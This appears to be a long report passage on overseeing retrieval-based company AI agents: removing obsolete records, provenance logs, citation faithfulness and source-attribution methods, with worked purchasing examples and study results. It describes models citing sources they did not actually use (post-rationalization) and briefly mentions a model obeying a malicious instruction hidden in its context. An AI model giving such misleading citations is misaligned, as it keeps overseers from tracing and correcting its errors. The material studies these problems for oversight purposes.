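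|---|---|---|
| Destroy A | A can't mislead the agent | Neither the agent nor an auditor can check A |
| Exclude A from the index | A can't mislead the agent | An auditor can check A, but the agent can't |
| Label A and keep it in the index | The agent has to notice the label and apply it | The agent can find A and see that it applied |

Destroying or excluding A works only if the company also deletes A's chunks from the vector database, where they can outlast the original file. The company also has to deal with the copies, because with A gone, C and D would still give a limit of 10,000, and the agent would have lost the only record showing where the figure came from and when it applied.

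Labeling retains the most information but relies on the model to use the label correctly, and the small models that Ahmed and colleagues tested often failed to apply a stated end date. The label must also reach the model with the text, which the revocation marks in Shen and colleagues' tests did not.

A company could combine the methods by giving the agent an index of current records and a second index of older ones, to search only when a question concerns the past. The agent would then have to recognize such questions, which is harder when they contain no date, as in "Why did we approve these laptops?" The company should also tell the agent that the second index exists, or the agent may find no purchasing policy for 2023 and report that the company had none.

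### The case for removing obsolete material

Records managers use the abbreviation ROT for redundant, obsolete or trivial material. The Queensland Government warns that keeping it "may lead to confusing or incorrect responses from AI" and recommends removing it continually. It adds that a system may use an outdated document instead of the final version because someone opened the outdated one recently. The guidance offers no measurements to support these warnings. The UK Government also tells officials to find and remove ROT, but the reasons it gives for consistent retention rules are lower costs, better accountability and easier reuse of information.

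The argument that removal improves an agent's recommendations has three premises:

1. An organization can identify redundant, obsolete and trivial material.
2. This material causes errors in the agent's recommendations.
3. Removing it costs less than the errors it would cause.

The first premise is most plausible for exact copies, which software can find easily. Recognizing a trivial record takes judgment, and recognizing an obsolete one requires knowing what replaced it. In 2022 the UK Cabinet Office used an automated tool to review over 5 million items in its old repositories and deleted more than 1.5 million of them. These figures show that large cleanups are possible, but not how many of the deletions were right.

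As an example of a target, the UK guide suggests that less than 1% of the items a tool marks as ROT should turn out to have historical value. At 1%, a deletion of 1.5 million items would destroy 15,000 valuable ones. For very large collections, the guide suggests checking 1,000 randomly selected judgments. Even if reviewers checked 1,000 planned deletions and found no mistakes, a fairly large number could remain. If 0.3% of the deletions were wrong, the chance of seeing none in the sample would be

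(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A tool that wrongly deleted 4,500 of 1.5 million items would have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing a check that requires a perfect score. Historical value is also the wrong test for what belongs in an agent's index, because a tool could correctly keep record A for its historical value and the agent would still find the old limit.

Müller and colleagues interviewed practitioners and reported 26 data-quality challenges, including uniqueness. The practitioners said exact duplicates add no information and should be removed, but near-duplicates are harder to handle because a small difference can either confuse a system or record a real change, as with exchange rates. Software may well classify records A and B as near-duplicates, and removing the wrong one would be worse than keeping both.

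If nobody is responsible for a record, nobody may have the authority to declare it obsolete. Even people responsible for a company's data also can't easily see which sources influence an agent's answers once software has turned the documents into vectors. The 16 interviews are good evidence that practitioners run into these problems, but Müller and colleagues did not test remedies or measure how the problems affect answers.

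The second premise holds better for some kinds of ROT than for others. Obsolete records cause errors, as the experiments with outdated documents showed. Redundant records can also cause errors if they repeat an old rule. But a redundant copy of a correct fact can prevent errors, as it often did in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, and a cleanup that kept only one copy of each record would remove that protection. Trivial records do harm mainly when they crowd better ones out of the search results.

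The benefit of a cleanup also depends heavily on whether the company can tell good records from bad ones. If it can't, deleting records may make its agent worse, as happened in Xiong and colleagues' study when a language model judged which memories to delete.

Whether removal is worth its cost can be written as a comparison. It pays if

n × d × h > r + w × v

where n is the number of questions the agent answers in a year, d is the fall in its error rate, and h is the average cost of an error. On the other side, r is the cost of reviewing the records, w is the number removed by mistake, and v is the average loss from each of those. With invented figures, suppose that the agent answers 10,000 questions, the error rate falls by one percentage point, and an error costs 200. The company saves 20,000. If the review costs 15,000 and the company wrongly destroys 100 records worth 100 each, it loses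 25,000, so the cleanup is a bad bargain.

The result changes if the company excludes those records from the index instead of destroying them. Someone who needs one can restore it, at a cost of perhaps 10, and the total falls to 16,000. The agent benefits just as much, because it can't read the records either way. Destroying them may still be worthwhile to save storage or protect privacy, but improving the agent's recommendations only justifies excluding them.

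### What a cleanup can lose

Agents need old records for more than audits. An employee may ask why the purchasing limit changed, whether a manager followed the rules at the time, or what the company promised a customer three years ago. An agent restricted to current records lacks the information to answer these questions, and it may answer wrongly by applying today's rule to an old decision.

The law can also require an organization to keep records or delete them. The code that the UK Government cites requires public bodies to define how long they keep information and to dispose of it when they no longer need it, while other rules require them to preserve records of historical value. The Queensland Government tells its public authorities to manage the prompts, responses and processing steps of generative AI as public records and keep them for the minimum periods. An authority may therefore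 have to keep a chatbot's wrong answer, but it doesn't have to let the chatbot search it. Private companies have different obligations, which vary by country and industry. They can usually meet a duty to keep a record while excluding it from an agent's searches, but excluding it doesn't satisfy a duty to delete it.

Jenkinson's worry about personal judgment also applies to choosing which records to index for an agent. Someone cleaning up personnel files might reasonably remove a note about a "personality clash" as trivial, although it may be the only trace of a harassment complaint. A rule that excludes all chat messages would remove many copies of old policies, but also warnings from employees who never write formal reports. Either choice would add to the archival silences already in the records.

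But leaving everything in does not make a collection neutral. Jo and Gebru argue that data collected without deliberate selection reproduce the biases of whatever process made them available. They compare "laissez-faire" collection, which gathers whatever is on the web, with archives that choose material to fit a written mission. They favor more intervention, with a record of what people added and left out. That seems the better answer to Jenkinson's objection, because a later reader can question a choice that somebody wrote down. The UK guide similarly suggests logging the date, title and reason for each deletion. A log of exclusions would be even more useful, because the company could reverse an exclusion.

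### How a changed collection changes answers

Even a sensible change to a collection can alter answers that nobody intended to alter. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, measured this by enlarging a collection of web pages while keeping the language model, instructions and search method the same. They divided the collection into seven parts and compared a system that could search one part with one that could search all seven. Both systems gave the model the top eight documents for each of 400 general-knowledge questions.

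A language model can give different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed. To allow for this, the researchers had the model answer each question twice with each collection. Another model then judged which answers stated the same fact, without knowing which collection they came from. For each question, the researchers calculated

D = w − c

where w is the average agreement between two answers from the same collection, and c is the average agreement between answers from different collections. If the model answers "Devastator" twice with the small collection and "Executor" twice with the large one, as it did when asked about Darth Vader's ship, w is 1, c is 0 and D is 1. If it gives one of each answer with both collections, w is 0 and c is 0.5, so D is −0.5. Such chance results cancel out on average when the collection has no effect.

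Across the 400 questions, answers from different collections disagreed 21.125% of the time, while answers from the same collection disagreed 10.875% of the time. The larger collection is therefore associated with an excess change of 10.25 percentage points. Subtracting the same-collection rate matters even more for exact wording, which differed 81.2% of the time between collections and 74.8% of the time within the same collection, a difference of 6.4 points.

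Accuracy, measured by exact matches with reference answers, fell by only 1.5 points. Two further tests found the same pattern:

| Test | Questions | Excess change in meaning | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 400 | 10.25 points | −1.5 points |
| A different set of questions | 200 | 2.1 points | +1.25 points |
| A second model, on some of the main questions | 100 | 8.75 points | +3.0 points |

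Accuracy hardly changed in the main test, partly because gains and losses offset each other. In 800 comparisons between the two collections, 46 answers stopped matching the reference and 34 began to match it. In another 155, the two answers differed in meaning but neither matched, so the score was unaffected. Some of those answers may have been correct, since a long answer that contains the right fact can fail an exact match.

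D is an average that includes small and negative values, so 10.25 points does not mean that the new collection changed 10.25% of the answers. Forty of the 400 questions met a stricter test, in which the two answers before the change agreed with each other and the two after it agreed on something else. These changes weren't necessarily mistakes. Asked who plays one television character, the model twice said it did not know with the small collection and twice gave the right name with the large one.

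Ning and Li only tested expanding the collection. Their formula gives the same value in either direction, so shrinking the collection from seven parts back to one would also score 10.25 points. But a cleanup removes chosen records, not six sevenths of a general collection, so its effect could be much smaller or larger. They also used a system that searches only once. An agent that keeps searching might correct a changed answer or build on it. They suggest using the same method to check the effect of removing duplicates but have not tried it.

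Before a cleanup, a company could use the method by asking the agent a set of real questions twice with the old index and twice with the new one. Someone would then need to read every answer that consistently changed, because the score doesn't show whether a change corrected an answer or made it wrong. If the purchasing company removed A, C and D from the index, it would want the answer about a purchase of 8,000 today to change and the answer about the same purchase in 2023 to stay the same.

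## Tracing a recommendation back to its sources

However carefully a company chooses its agent's records, some wrong advice will get through, and someone then has to work out where it came from. Suppose the purchasing agent retrieves passages from record A (the 2022 policy), record C (the onboarding guide that copies A's rule) and the company's travel policy. It recommends approving a purchase of 8,000 with one quote, and it cites C. An overseer can ask three questions about this recommendation, and each needs a different method:

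| Question | How to find out | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent read? | Look at a log of the run | A, C and the travel policy |
| What supports its claim? | Compare the claim with the records | A and C contain the rule, but neither is a good reason to believe it today, because B replaced A |
| What influenced its output? | Change or remove a record and run the model again | Unknown until someone tries |

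The records an agent read, the records that influenced a claim, and the records that support it can differ. The agent read the travel policy, for example, but the policy probably had no effect. If the model mistakes a limit on hotel bills for a limit on purchases, the record containing that limit influences the claim without supporting it. A record that does support the claim may have had no influence, because the model took the rule from another copy.

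### Recording what the agent read

Execution provenance is a structured record of what an agent read and did in one run, and of how those items are related. The usual vocabulary for it comes from the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a file. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organization or running software. Seven core relations connect them:

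| Relation | Example from the purchasing run |
|---|---|
| Usage | The answering step used passages from A and C |
| Generation | The answering step produced the recommendation |
| Communication | The answering step used what the search step had produced |
| Derivation | The limit in the recommendation comes from A |
| Association | The purchasing agent carried out the answering step |
| Attribution | The recommendation is the purchasing agent's |
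| Delegation | The purchasing agent acted for the finance department |

Derivation is the relation an overseer most wants to know about, and the hardest to establish. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Derivation requires usage, but usage alone is not enough, and W3C deliberately does not specify in its standard how to decide whether a derivation exists.

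If a complete usage log does not include record B, B's text cannot have affected the answer, so the search failed to deliver the current rule. If B does appear, the model had the current rule and still gave a wrong answer. The log should store a snapshot of each passage, not just a link to the file, because the collection changes over time.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends this vocabulary to AI agents. It adds the AI agent as a type of PROV agent, along with activities for running a tool and calling a language model. Each model call uses a prompt and a particular model with its settings, and generates a response. Developers capture most of this by adding a line of code above each tool and sending model calls through a wrapper that stores the prompt and the response.

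The resulting graph should help people find which input led to a decision, which later outputs it affected, and where wrong data entered and how it spread. Souza and colleagues demonstrated it on a metal 3D printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model simulates the possible settings, a routine scores them, and an agent that calls GPT-4o picks one, based partly on its earlier decisions. One bad choice can therefore affect many later layers. The demonstration shows that a graph can represent such a process, but the researchers did not measure how often someone using the graph finds the source of an error. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still unfinished.

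With such a graph, the overseer at the purchasing company could trace the recommendation only to the whole prompt. The graph would show that the model had received A, C and the travel policy, but it wouldn't distinguish the passages that affected the recommendation from the one that didn't.

### What more logging cannot settle

More detailed logging would not solve this problem, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, explain in a survey of 71 works. They define nine relations between the items in an agent's run and group them into four families, according to the evidence that each requires:

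| Family | Relations | How to establish them |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Use, generate, update | Mostly from the log |
| Content derivation | Derive | Check whether one text is a transformation of the other |
| Causal | Trigger, depend on | Usually by changing something and running the agent again |
| Semantic support | Support, contradict, invalidate | Compare the contents |

To establish that one record invalidates another, someone needs to know their dates and which one has authority, as well as what they say.

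The survey also distinguishes links by their origin. The software that runs the agent can log a link as it happens, a person or a model can infer it afterward, or the agent can declare it. Citations and anything else the model writes about its own reasoning are declared links, which are the weakest kind because a model can mention a passage it didn't use or act on one without mentioning it.

Wang and colleagues recommend that a company that wants to audit its agent log each step and spend the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun the agent with something changed and on people who judge, by a fixed standard, whether the sources support the recommendation. Logging every token would cost more and wouldn't show which sources influenced the recommendation or whether they support it.

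The survey also catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that tests the complete chain across evidence, tools, memory, safety and recovery from errors. Some benchmarks check whether a source supports a claim, and others check whether someone can find the faulty step in a failed run. Neither of the two memory benchmarks tests whether a stored item can be traced to its source. The survey started from 15 works and followed citations from there, and no second person independently checked the ratings, so it may have missed a suitable benchmark. Still, developers have no obvious standard test to prove that their system can trace a wrong recommendation back to the flawed record.

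### Logs that reveal tampering

An overseer also needs a reason to trust the log. An administrator can usually edit an ordinary log without leaving a trace, and the person checking it often works outside the organization that keeps it. Wang and colleagues reviewed published descriptions of logging and provenance systems and report finding no mention of protection against later changes.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that adds such protection. The system collects the record of a run into one file and computes its hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the file does. It then signs the file with a secret key, obtains a trusted timestamp, and adds an entry to a log that only accepts additions. If anyone later edits the file, the hash and signature will no longer match it.

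The system detected all three kinds of tampering in its tests. It also recorded every model call and every tool call made through the standard interface it supports. But it captured only 65% of the kinds of evidence that ten test scenarios should have produced, because it does not yet cover some types of event. A record's absence from the log is therefore weaker evidence that the record never reached the model.

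A valid signature also cannot show that the log was true when it was signed. Whoever holds the key can sign a false record, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that no later check would detect it. Sealing therefore helps establish only that the log is authentic. Even a perfectly sealed log could prove that the agent read a rule without showing that the rule had expired.

NovaFabric can also replay a run by supplying the model's stored responses instead of calling the model again. This helps reconstruct what happened, but only 2 of 10 runs that used tools finished replaying, because the system did not yet supply stored tool results. This kind of replay cannot show what influenced a response, because the same stored response would come back even if the overseer removed C before replaying the run.

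### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation seems to answer all three questions by naming a source that the agent read, that supports the claim and that led the agent to make it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) pointed out that earlier evaluations had mostly checked only support. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model also retrieved the document and the document influenced the statement.

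When asked for the capital of Germany, a model may answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a document that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The answer and citation would be the same if the model had relied on the document, so comparing them with the document can't reveal whether it did. Some systems add citations in a separate step after the model has written its answer, so those citations can't reflect how the model produced it.

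To detect post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues devised a planting test:

1. A model answers a question from several passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from one of its statements into a passage that it did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage.

By this test, the model post-rationalized up to 57% of its citations. The study tested only one model, Command R+.

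Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still in its context.

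They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. These are the percentages of statements for which each model cited the altered passage after the researchers had copied four words into it:

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
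| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Training for correct answers did not make the citations more faithful, and R-Search did slightly worse than the model it came from. The test was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. The models normally search for themselves, but in this test they all received the same five passages and could not search.

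Khan and Bhuyan added a control in which they planted nothing. The control rate in the table is zero by design because they planted words only in passages that the model had not cited for that statement. In another version of the test, they chose passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. On NQ, the original model had cited the passage in all 69 cases before the change and cited it somewhere in its answer in 58 of them afterward, so the high count does not show that the planted words caused the citations.

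The results show that shared wording can attract a citation. It is less certain that every moved citation is unfaithful, because the changed cartoon summary contains part of the claim, which gave the model some reason to cite it, though a poor one. Staying in place also doesn't prove that a citation is faithful.

Company files often share wording. C and D repeat A's whole rule, so an agent could take the limit from A but cite the onboarding guide. An overseer who followed the citation and corrected only the guide would leave the old policy in place.

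### How a model decides to cite

To find out what happens inside a model when it cites, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied the internal activity of individual components from one run into the other. For each change they calculated

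score = (d_changed − d_irrelevant) / (d_relevant − d_irrelevant)

where d is the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. A score of 1 means that copying the activity of one component into the run with the irrelevant document fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means that it had no effect.

The decision to cite depended on several components. Early in the network, the model appeared to mark that the name in the question, "Uganda", also occurred in the document. Components in the middle layers passed this signal on, and later ones combined it into a decision. Disrupting one middle-layer component reduced the tendency to cite by more than 60%, but no component could produce a citation alone.

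The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors in whether it cited a document, although one would expect it to matter a great deal if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a model may decide whether to cite in a process that runs alongside the writing of the answer and relies on shallow cues such as matching names. That would explain why a few planted words can move a citation. But they studied only whether one small model cites a single document, and their method locates the components involved without tracing the connections between them.

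### Answers from memory with a citation attached

The planting test leaves the facts in the documents unchanged, but Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed them in *Cited but Unused*. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, and replaced it in every passage with a false one. The model was relying on the passages if it then gave the false number, and on memory if it repeated the original.

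| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The models from 3B upward cited sources about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages. The rates depend on how implausible the false year is, and the table uses years that were wrong by 18 to 40 years. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell to 4.6% with errors of 2 to 5 years and rose to 16.3% with errors of more than a century. Some of these models may therefore have read the passage and rejected an absurd date rather than ignored the passage.

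Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an automatic support checker could identify the answers from memory. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen memory answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5, and the checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55. They attribute this to post-rationalization, in which the model picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good explanation in ordinary use, but it doesn't fit this experiment, because they had removed the original number from every passage. With Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 passages cited for memory answers contained the number in the answer. A good checker should have detected the mismatch, so the result is better evidence that this checker was weak with numbers.

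This failure is less of a risk for companies, because no model learned the purchasing company's limit in training. A model could still apply a general idea of how companies buy things and cite A. The overseer's more pressing problem is to tell which of several retrieved records determined the recommendation.

### Measuring influence by removing sources

The direct way to measure a record's influence is to take it out and see what changes. This is the leave-one-out method. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* defines the score of source i as

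sᵢ = log p(Y | X, Q) − log p(Y | X without i, Q)

where Q is the question, X is the full set of sources, Y is the model's original response, and p is the probability that the model gives to that response. A large score means that the response becomes much less likely without the source. The model doesn't have to write a new answer each time, since the software only computes how probable the old one would be. But with n sources it needs n extra passes through the model, one for each removal.

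Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the number of passes by removing many sources at once. Their method removes random subsets of the sources, records how probable the original response remains each time, and fits the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i is kept and 0 if it is removed, and the weight wᵢ is its estimated influence. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero because usually only a few sentences matter to any statement. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 passes were enough, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98.

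The researchers tested the method on two small models and three sets of tasks. With 32 passes, it matched or beat leave-one-out and three methods that need less compute at finding sentences whose removal made the response less likely. When they hid a malicious instruction in the context and the model followed it, the method ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time. An overseer could also use the method to find a passage that the model misread. A support checker would miss that passage because it doesn't support the claim.

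Other tests gave weaker results. For 1,000 questions, *TokenShapley* (2025) compared the five sentences that ContextCite ranked highest with reference answers. With 256 passes, ContextCite found 52% of the reference sentences, and 34% of its choices matched the reference. With 8 passes, it found 43%, and 27% of its choices matched. A choice that doesn't match may still be right, since a model can rely on a sentence that an annotator wouldn't cite. Abbas and colleagues tested a different task, recognizing answers that came from memory. Leave-one-out had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it on, about the same as guessing.

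### Two copies of the same rule

Removal-based methods have particular trouble with copies. Suppose now that the purchasing agent has retrieved only A and C, and that these are its chances of recommending "approve" for the purchase of 8,000:

| Records in the context | Chance of "approve" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.9 |
| C only | 0.9 |
| A and C | 0.9 |

The records matter, because the chance falls from 0.9 to 0.1 without them. But removing only A or only C leaves it at 0.9, so each record's leave-one-out score, measured by the change in probability, is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The logarithmic version also gives 0. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same failure in training data, where two owners of nearly identical material would both appear to have contributed almost nothing.

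An overseer could easily misread these zeros. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses a rule that attributes a response to the model's own knowledge if no source has a positive leave-one-out score. Here, that rule would attribute the error to the model's own knowledge, even though it came entirely from the company's files.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by considering every combination of sources. For source i among n sources, it is

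φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other sources, including the empty set. |S| is the number of sources in the set, and v(S) is the chance of "approve" when the context contains only those sources. The formula gives the average effect of adding source i when the sources arrive in random order. With two records there are only two orders. If A comes first, it raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.9. If it comes second, it changes nothing:

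φ(A) = ½ (0.9 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.9) = 0.4

The calculation for C is identical, so each record gets 0.4, and together they account for the full difference of 0.8. ContextCite would also detect the pair, as long as some of its random subsets left out both records.

The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows very quickly with the number of sources, because n sources have 2ⁿ combinations. Ten sources have 1,024, and twenty have over a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that exact calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents, and that a faster approximation assumes the documents are independent. Documents retrieved for the same question usually overlap. The assumption fails in those cases, which are also the ones where Shapley values are most useful.

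*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids testing combinations of sources by scoring how well each source supports the main points of the answer and calculating Shapley values from those scores. This takes much less computation, but the method uses only the question, the sources and the finished response, so a source can score well without having influenced the model.

Many commercial models do not provide the probabilities that these methods need, which adds to the expense. An overseer would have to run the agent repeatedly and count how often it recommends approval. If the true chance is 0.9, 100 runs give an estimate with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03. For ten retrieved records, leave-one-out would take 1,100 runs at that precision and exact Shapley values 102,400. Few companies would pay for that many runs to explain one purchase of laptops, though they might to explain a fatal accident.

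### Removing all the copies together

Shapley values divide the credit among copies, so each copy looks less important as the number of copies grows. If the agent had also retrieved D, and any one of the three records were enough to raise the chance to 0.9, each would score only 0.27. An overseer who investigated only records with scores above 0.3 would ignore all three.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how much difference copies make in long documents such as financial reports, where a sentence may repeat a figure from a chart. About one in five questions in their main sample had a copy of a required fact outside the location that the benchmark listed as the source. The researchers covered that location, asked the question again, and then covered every copy they knew of:

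| Model | Still correct with the listed source covered | Still correct with every known copy covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% |

For 41–56% of these answers, covering the listed source changed nothing, but covering all the copies made the answer wrong. Someone who tested only the listed source would have concluded that the answer did not depend on it. The percentages are based on only 25 to 32 answers per model, and the researchers chose cases in which a copy was present. When they ran ContextCite on the text-only model, the listed source received about a third of the credit it received when there was no copy, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0.

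They also built a tool that automatically finds copies and covers them together. It found roughly half of the pages with copies, but in the three open models it achieved 78% of the additional effect of covering every known copy, partly because it only had to find the copies in the model's input.

In the purchasing case, removing A and C together lowers the chance of "approve" from 0.9 to 0.1, so the pair has an influence of 0.8. This requires only one extra test, but the overseer has to know that C is a copy of A. Some methods would give A and C little credit. The one in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) deliberately gives less credit to any source whose content the model could recover from the rest of the context, which suits someone who wants a short list of unique evidence.

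Removing both records shows that the recommendation depended on the old rule, but not which copy of the rule the model used. Yuan and colleagues stress that when two passages contain the same fact, no combination of removals can identify which one the model used. The distinction hardly matters to the purchasing company, since both records need correcting.

It matters more where the overseer removes A and C from. Deleting them from the stored context tests what that one answer depended on. To test whether the correction would work, the overseer has to delete them from the search index and run the agent again. The results may differ because, with A and C gone, D could move up in the ranking and supply the same limit. An agent that searches in several steps might also change its later queries, so the overseer would need to repeat the whole run, not just the final model call.

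### Where the trail stops

Even if the overseer establishes that the recommendation depended on the limit in A and C, the execution provenance ends at the two passages that the agent retrieved. It does not show that C's author copied A, that the finance director approved A, or that B later replaced it. That information belongs to archival provenance and the company's list of replacements, and most of it dates from long before the run began. Without it, the overseer sees two company documents that agree with the agent and may decide that the recommendation was right. The citations in Jiang and colleagues' memory experiment had the same weakness, since 97% of the wrong answers that followed a distortion cited the altered record.

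PROV is general enough to connect the two histories. InterPARES Trust even quotes W3C's definition of provenance in its database of archival terms. The company could record that C derives from A and that B is a revision of A. An overseer could then follow the links from the recommendation to C, then to A, and then to B, the current rule. But someone has to enter those links. The log of the agent's run can't supply them, because the person who wrote the onboarding guide copied the rule years earlier without noting its source.

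Records that agents write could have a better trail than this, since software can store a link to the sources when it writes a record. If the agent that drafted record E, the minute about the laptops, had attached an identifier for its run, an overseer could go from E to the manager's approval, then to the first recommendation and finally to A. One step would remain uncertain, because the overseer could tell from a log that the manager received the recommendation before approving the purchase, but not that the manager relied on it. Such trails also have to last. In the systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed, separate security tools did most of the tracking of how memories influenced an agent, and what they recovered was not kept after the session ended.

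Tracing back from what the agent read also can't identify a record that it never retrieved. B was not in the context, so an overseer can't test its effect by removing it. An overseer who knows about B can add it instead and run the model again. If the chance of "approve" falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the absence of B explains the error just as well as the presence of A does. But this works only for a record that exists, so it could not reveal the near misses that the South warehouse's manager never reported.

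## Whether overseers can find the flaw

An overseer can have a full trail for a recommendation and still approve it. The claim that provenance tracking makes oversight effective has four premises:

1. The trail contains every record that could have shaped the recommendation.
2. Someone with the power to correct an error reads the trail.
3. What that person reads reveals the flaw.
4. There is still time to prevent the harm or undo it.

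An error gets through if any of these fails, so the chance of catching one is a product:

P(caught) = c × r × s × t

Here c is the chance that the trail is complete, r the chance that someone reads a complete trail, s the chance that the reader then recognizes the flaw, and t the chance that this happens in time. Suppose that c is 0.9, r is 0.5, s is 0.2 and t is 0.8:

| Improvement | Share of errors caught |
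|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Every trail is complete (c = 1) | 8% |
| Someone reads every trail (r = 1) | 14% |
| Trails reveal most flaws (s = 0.8) | 29% |

The numbers are invented, but a company that already logs most of what its agent reads will gain little from logging the rest. Incomplete logs can still be a problem, because logging software can miss events and a log of what an agent read won't include records the agent never retrieved.

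### A correct citation to a wrong rule

The main objection to the argument concerns premise 3. Checking an answer against its source can't reveal that the source is wrong. If the purchasing agent cites record A for the limit of 10,000, a careful overseer will open A, find the limit and approve the answer.

The check is still worth doing because it catches invented claims and misread passages. But as models get better at reporting what they read, a growing share of the remaining errors will come from the records, and the check doesn't catch those.

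An overseer who already knows the subject is in a better position. Someone in the finance department who sees "Purchasing policy, 2022" in the trail may remember that a newer policy exists. The employee who asked the agent probably won't, which is why the employee asked. For that reader, the trail has to include information that the cited passage lacks:

| Flaw | What the citation shows | What would reveal the flaw |
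|---|---|---|
| A no longer applies | A policy that agrees with the answer | Validity: "applied until February 28, 2025" |
| The agent used a draft | A document that looks like a policy | Status: "draft, never approved" |
| Another record disagrees | Only the record that agrees | Known conflicts: "B gives a limit of 5,000" |
| C repeats A | Two sources that agree | Origin: "limit copied from A" |
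| A manager reported few near misses | Ten accurate reports | Coverage: how the company collects reports |

An empty field for a record's replacement could mean either that nothing replaced the record or that nobody looked. This could mislead people as well as models, so an entry such as "No replacement found, last checked in June 2026" is safer.

### What people do with sources

Citations can make people trust an answer more without giving them a good reason to. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

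Kim, Vaughan and colleagues got a more encouraging result the same year in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment with 308 participants. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong, but sources made them rely less on the wrong ones.

The two studies measured different things, since a person can report more trust in cited answers and still reject a wrong one after reading the source. A source can expose a wrong answer by contradicting it. Record A doesn't contradict the agent's answer, so someone who opens it gets no warning, and Kim and colleagues' result probably doesn't carry over to stale records.

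Warnings and opposing evidence seem more promising. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 people check claims. People relied too much on a model's explanation when it was wrong, but less so when the model's output included arguments both for and against the claim. In experiments by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, people comparing products with an AI search tool spotted much more of its incorrect information when colored highlighting marked the doubtful parts. These results favor showing an overseer "B gives a limit of 5,000" next to the answer rather than behind a link. However, the participants were members of the public, and neither study tested outdated company records.

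Professionals rely too much on AI as well. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. These are the percentages they rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion was correct | Suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 |
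| Extensive | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Correct suggestions helped the radiologists, which explains part of each gap. But even the most experienced radiologists, who could see the mammograms themselves, rated fewer than half correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

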